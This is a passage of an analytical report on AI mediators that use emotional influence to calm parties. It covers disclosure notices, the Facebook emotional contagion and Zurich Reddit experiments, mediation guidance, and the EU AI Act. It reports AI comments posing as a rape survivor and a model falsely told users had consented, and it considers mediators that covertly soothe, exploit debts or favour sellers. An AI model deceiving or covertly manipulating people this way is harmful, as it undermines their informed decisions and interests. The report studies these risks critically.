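> The mediator in this chat is an AI system run by Example Mediation. It estimates from your words how upset you are. If it judges that anger is making it hard for you and the seller to understand each other, it may suggest a break, acknowledge that you are upset, or ask how things might look to the seller. Example Mediation chose this aim. The seller pays our fee, which is the same whether or not you settle. In our tests, buyers who received calming messages accepted about $2 less than buyers who did not. The mediator will not change your words unless you approve the new version. It will ask you before it uses your family, health or money troubles to influence either side. You can stop the calming messages at any time by typing "terms only", and you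 can ask for a human mediator at no cost.

This notice covers all five facts in about 150 words, but an alert buyer would still wonder how accurate the estimates are, whether the mediator will mistake blunt language for rage, and whether it suggests breaks to buyers more often than to sellers. The flat fee removes one reason to push for settlement, but the seller could still take its business elsewhere if the mediator cost it too much money.

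The average loss of $2 in the test could mean that almost everyone lost a little, or that a few people gave up the whole refund. The buyers may also have settled more often, and some may have thought it worth losing $2 to finish sooner. Role-players may have behaved differently from customers who had lost their own money.

Even with the "terms only" setting, a clear offer in plain language may calm the buyer. The operator can promise to leave out deliberate soothing, but it can't guarantee that its messages will have no emotional effect.

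The notice doesn't cover how the mediator will influence the seller. This matters to the buyer because a mediator that praised the seller for offering $50 could make the buyer's task harder. The mediator can't reveal everything the seller tells it in private, but the operator could show each party the other's notice and chosen settings. SMC recommends that mediators thinking of using AI ask themselves whether they would be comfortable explaining to both parties what information they gave the tool and why. An operator could ask the same question about every emotional technique it plans to use.

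### Whether openness defeats the purpose

If calming people worked only when they didn't know about it, a mediator that asked for consent would make it ineffective. The evidence so far doesn't settle whether knowing removes the effect, because most experiments disclose who wrote a message but not how it is meant to affect the reader.

In *AI and Mediation*, McLaughlin is pessimistic about AI's interpersonal abilities. McLaughlin's slides call emotional exchange the dimension most central to mediation and cite Rubin and colleagues' finding that sympathy works less well when people think it came from a machine. But an "AI" label reveals only the first of the five facts. Someone who reads "This message is meant to make you less angry" might react very differently, and no experiment seems to have tested this in a live dispute with an AI mediator.

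Two experiments had different results when people knew about the influence. In Smith and colleagues' experiment, labels naming a harmful adviser's tactics greatly reduced the adviser's effect on people's beliefs. But in Costa and colleagues' debate experiment, people felt more powerful when their own voices sounded deeper, even though they all noticed the change.

Neither experiment tested a mediator meant to help, but the second suggests that an influence on people's feelings can persist even when they notice it. An operator that says its mediator has to work in secret should therefore provide evidence.

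Telling the parties about these techniques probably affects some more than others. A ten-minute break gives anger time to fade even if both parties know why the mediator suggested it. Insincere praise would probably lose much of its effect, but few people would agree to it anyway. Sincere sympathy is worth keeping, and disclosure may weaken it too. A buyer who has just read about "calming messages" may take even a deserved acknowledgement of their disappointment as a tactic.

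An operator could test how disclosure affects the parties by telling a random half of them the purpose of each calming message. It should compare the two groups' settlements as well as their moods, because a party who stays angrier may get a better deal.

### Two experiments on people who hadn't agreed

Two well-known studies show what can go wrong when researchers decide that asking people would be impractical or would spoil the result.

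Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014), in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, changed what 689,003 Facebook users saw for a week in 2012. They withheld a share of friends' posts containing positive words from some users, and a share of those containing negative words from others. People who saw fewer positive posts then used slightly fewer positive words themselves, about one fewer in every thousand words, and slightly more negative words.

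For consent, the researchers relied on the data policy that people accepted when they opened a Facebook account. Many users were outraged, and the journal published an editorial expression of concern about informed consent and the chance to opt out. People who had accepted a general policy years earlier hadn't been told that Facebook might try to alter their mood, or why. Consent to an AI mediator would have the same weakness if only the terms of service mentioned emotional influence.

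Defenders of the study replied that Facebook was already choosing which posts people saw, so an experiment at least showed what effect those choices had. This argument has some force in mediation, because a company that never tests its mediator's soothing tone doesn't know whether the tone costs buyers money, and skipping the test doesn't protect them. But the company can test the tone on volunteers who know they are in a study of emotional influence, even if they learn only afterwards which version they received.

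The effect in Facebook's experiment was small, and it was measured by the words people used rather than the feelings they reported. Its size didn't settle the dispute over the company's methods. People objected partly because Facebook had tried to make some of them feel worse without asking. A party who discovers that a mediator secretly tried to make them feel guilty may object in the same way, even if the attempt failed.

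The University of Zurich experiment, which became public in 2025, was about persuasion more than emotion. Researchers posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to change it. The accounts posed as real people, including a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor. For some comments, a language model first guessed personal details such as the user's age, gender and politics from their past posts. In the instructions for this step, the researchers falsely told the model that the users had given informed consent.

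The forum's moderators learned of the experiment only when the researchers told them, and then complained to the university. Reddit threatened legal action, and the researchers decided not to publish. They had reported in a draft that the AI comments changed people's minds several times as often as human comments did.

The researchers argued that people would have behaved differently if they had known about the experiment. The forum's users had, in a sense, agreed to have their minds changed, but only by arguments from other people, and the forum's rules banned undisclosed AI comments. They hadn't agreed to read comments from an AI posing as a rape survivor, or to have a system study their past posts before choosing an argument.

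The same distinction applies to the jersey dispute. Someone who agrees to mediation knows the mediator may try to change how they see the other side. That doesn't mean they have agreed to a mediator that writes "I lost a nephew too" or searches their old messages for signs of loneliness. Telling them afterwards would let them complain, but they would already have signed the settlement.

### What guidance for mediators covers

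Several organisations have issued guidance on AI in mediation since 2025. Nearly all of it is for human mediators who use AI as a tool, and it mainly covers confidentiality, accuracy, bias and human responsibility.

The International Bar Association (IBA) published the first guidance of this kind, *Guidelines on the use of generative AI in mediation* (2025). It suggests how mediators, parties, their representatives and institutions could use generative AI, and how to manage the risks. According to Slaw, the safeguards concern party autonomy, privacy, neutrality and a balanced process. In the IBA's sample statement, users identify their AI tools, acknowledge their data protection duties and confirm that they won't treat the output as final. Party autonomy could be a reason to forbid emotional pressure, but the buyer wouldn't learn from any of these disclosures that the mediator was trying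 to calm them.

In 2026 the National Center for Technology and Dispute Resolution and the International Council for Online Dispute Resolution released guidance for judges, lawyers, mediators and arbitrators. According to UMass Amherst's *UMass-Based Center Issues New Guidance on AI Use in Dispute Resolution*, the two organizations tell them to disclose their use of AI, understand their tools and remain responsible for decisions, and provide a checklist on matters such as access, fairness and data protection. The university lists bias, data security and a lack of transparency as risks, but does not mention emotional influence.

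The Family Mediation Council's two-page *Guidance on the use of AI in Family Mediation* (2026) asks British family mediators to obtain clients' consent to AI tools, check the output, and consider whether a tool creates safeguarding risks or makes the mediator look biased. It warns that misusing a tool could make a conflict worse, but doesn't discuss using one to change how clients feel.

AAA-ICDR's *AAAi Standards* also leave out emotional influence, but they go further than most by addressing organisations that build AI for dispute resolution. Under the standards, these organisations should clearly explain their development choices, which presumably include a decision to make an AI mediator calm angry parties. Human mediators and arbitrators should tell participants how AI informs their work.

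Virginia's best practices don't mention changing emotions either, but they warn mediators not to conceal the purpose of a technology. A mediator who used AI to make an angry message more acceptable, and described the AI only as "drafting software", would arguably be ignoring this warning. Slaw's *AI and ADR Neutrals* (2026) suggests that parties may expect to know when technology materially influences a neutral's analysis or recommendations. That wording would not cover a soothing message that contained no analysis or recommendations.

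SMC's guide comes closest to the subject. It gives mediators an AI prompt for rewriting an inflammatory statement in calm language without changing its substance, and for predicting how each party might react to the original and the rewrite. The guide leaves the human mediator to gauge the mood in the room, respond to emotion and decide whether to intervene. It also warns against letting AI wording replace the mediator's own assessment of the parties' feelings.

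But SMC's sample statement doesn't list rewording for emotional effect among its examples of what the AI may do. A mediator could use the prompt and the unchanged statement together without telling the buyer that an AI had predicted the seller's reaction and helped choose a version the seller would like. SMC also tells mediators to use AI to support the process, not to influence the outcome. That is hard to do with a calming message, because mediators usually want people to be calmer so that they can reach an agreement.

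Most of this guidance is also difficult to apply when no human is running the session. SMC and Virginia tell mediators to review AI-generated content before relying on it. A company could comply by having a person approve each message, but an AI that replies by itself in a live chat would not comply. If courts or professional bodies enforced these documents strictly, they would rule out such a mediator regardless of whether it calmed people fairly. For now, much of the guidance is voluntary. The options McLaughlin lists for regulators include compulsory disclosure and separate standards for preparing a case and for taking part in a live session.

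### What the EU AI Act covers

The AI Act regulates the systems themselves, so it applies even where there is no human mediator to follow professional guidance. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the law marked with this year's changes, shows that the Act also covers companies outside the European Union if people in the Union use their systems' output. An American company that used AI to mediate a refund dispute for a customer in Paris would therefore have to comply.

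**Manipulation.** Article 5 bans marketing, supplying or using an AI system that uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if two further conditions are met. The technique must seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision, or be meant to, and the resulting decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. According to *Prohibited practices*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, the ban has applied since 2 February 2025 and requires a case-by-case assessment.

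The European Commission's non-binding guidelines answer some of the questions that philosophers disagree about. The ban on manipulation can apply even if nobody intended to manipulate, because a system can learn manipulative techniques from its training data or from the rewards it receives in training. It can also apply when people know that the system is trying to influence them but can't resist. Open persuasion is lawful, even when it appeals to emotions, if it gives people accurate information and leaves them able to decide.

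The altered voice could count as a subliminal technique and the secretly softened message as a deceptive one. Losing $25 on a jersey almost certainly isn't significant harm, but a manipulated divorce or dismissal settlement might cause it. The Act also mentions harm to groups, so a regulator might argue that a small loss to each of 100,000 buyers should count. However, the Commission says that the bans should be interpreted narrowly. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

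Consumer law may be more useful for small disputes. The Commission points out that, under the Union's rules on unfair commercial practices, a regulator only has to prove that a practice is likely to affect an average consumer's decision, not that it actually distorted anyone's behaviour. If a shop used an AI mediator to talk customers out of refunds, these rules could apply even if each customer lost little.

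A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or specific social or economic situation, again only where significant harm is likely. It might protect a party in desperate financial trouble from a mediator that used their debts to get a concession, but grief over a dying nephew isn't one of the listed vulnerabilities.

**Emotion recognition.** The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers emotions or intentions from biometric data, meaning data about someone's physical or behavioural characteristics, such as their face, voice or way of moving. The Commission's guidelines say that inferring emotion from the content of written text doesn't use biometric data. Their example is the tone of an article, but the reasoning should also apply to an angry chat message. A mediator could therefore score the buyer's insults without falling under these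 rules. It would fall under them if it inferred emotion from the rhythm of the buyer's keystrokes, because the way someone types is biometric data.

The Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The Commission says the ban covers a system that monitors the emotional tone of a team's video calls, even if its purpose is to prevent conflict, and justifies the ban by the imbalance of power at work. Consent isn't an exception, so an employee's agreement doesn't make it lawful for an employer to use a mediator that infers emotions from voices, though the employer could use one that reads only text.

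A call centre may use AI to detect anger in its customers' voices, but not in its employees'. If the buyer and the shop assistant in the jersey dispute spoke to an AI mediator by phone, the mediator could lawfully estimate the buyer's anger but probably not the assistant's. If it responded only to the buyer's voice, it would try to calm only the buyer.

**Disclosure.** Article 50 requires providers to design AI systems so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Anyone who uses an emotion recognition system must also tell the people exposed to it that it is in use. These duties began on 2 August 2026. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) says that systems already on the market had until 2 December, and *Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that the extra time was for the machine-readable marking of AI-generated content.

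**Dispute resolution.** The Act's list of high-risk systems includes AI that helps courts research and interpret facts and law and apply the law to a case, and AI used in a similar way in alternative dispute resolution. According to the Act's preamble, the latter counts when the outcome has legal effects for the parties, as a signed settlement does. An AI mediator that predicted what a court would award might well be high-risk. This is much less clear for one that only soothed the parties and proposed trades, because it wouldn't be applying the law.

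High-risk systems will have to meet requirements for risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), these duties begin on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), explains the delay by saying that the technical standards and national arrangements companies needed weren't ready.

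The table shows how the Act treats different kinds of AI mediator as of December 2026.

| What the mediator does | Position under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Chats with the parties | They must be told that it is an AI, unless this is obvious |
| Infers anger only from what they write | No specific rule on emotion recognition |
| Infers a customer's anger from their voice | Lawful if the customer is told; high-risk duties begin in December 2027 |
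| Infers an employee's anger from their voice or face at work | Banned, except for medical or safety reasons |
| Manipulates a party into a significantly harmful decision | Banned |
| Interprets facts and law to help settle a claim | Probably high-risk; duties begin in December 2027 |

The scores that a text-based mediator gives the parties are personal data, so data protection law still applies to them. But the AI Act's disclosure rules require the operator to tell the jersey buyer only that the mediator is an AI, not that it scores the anger in each message and chooses its replies to reduce that anger.
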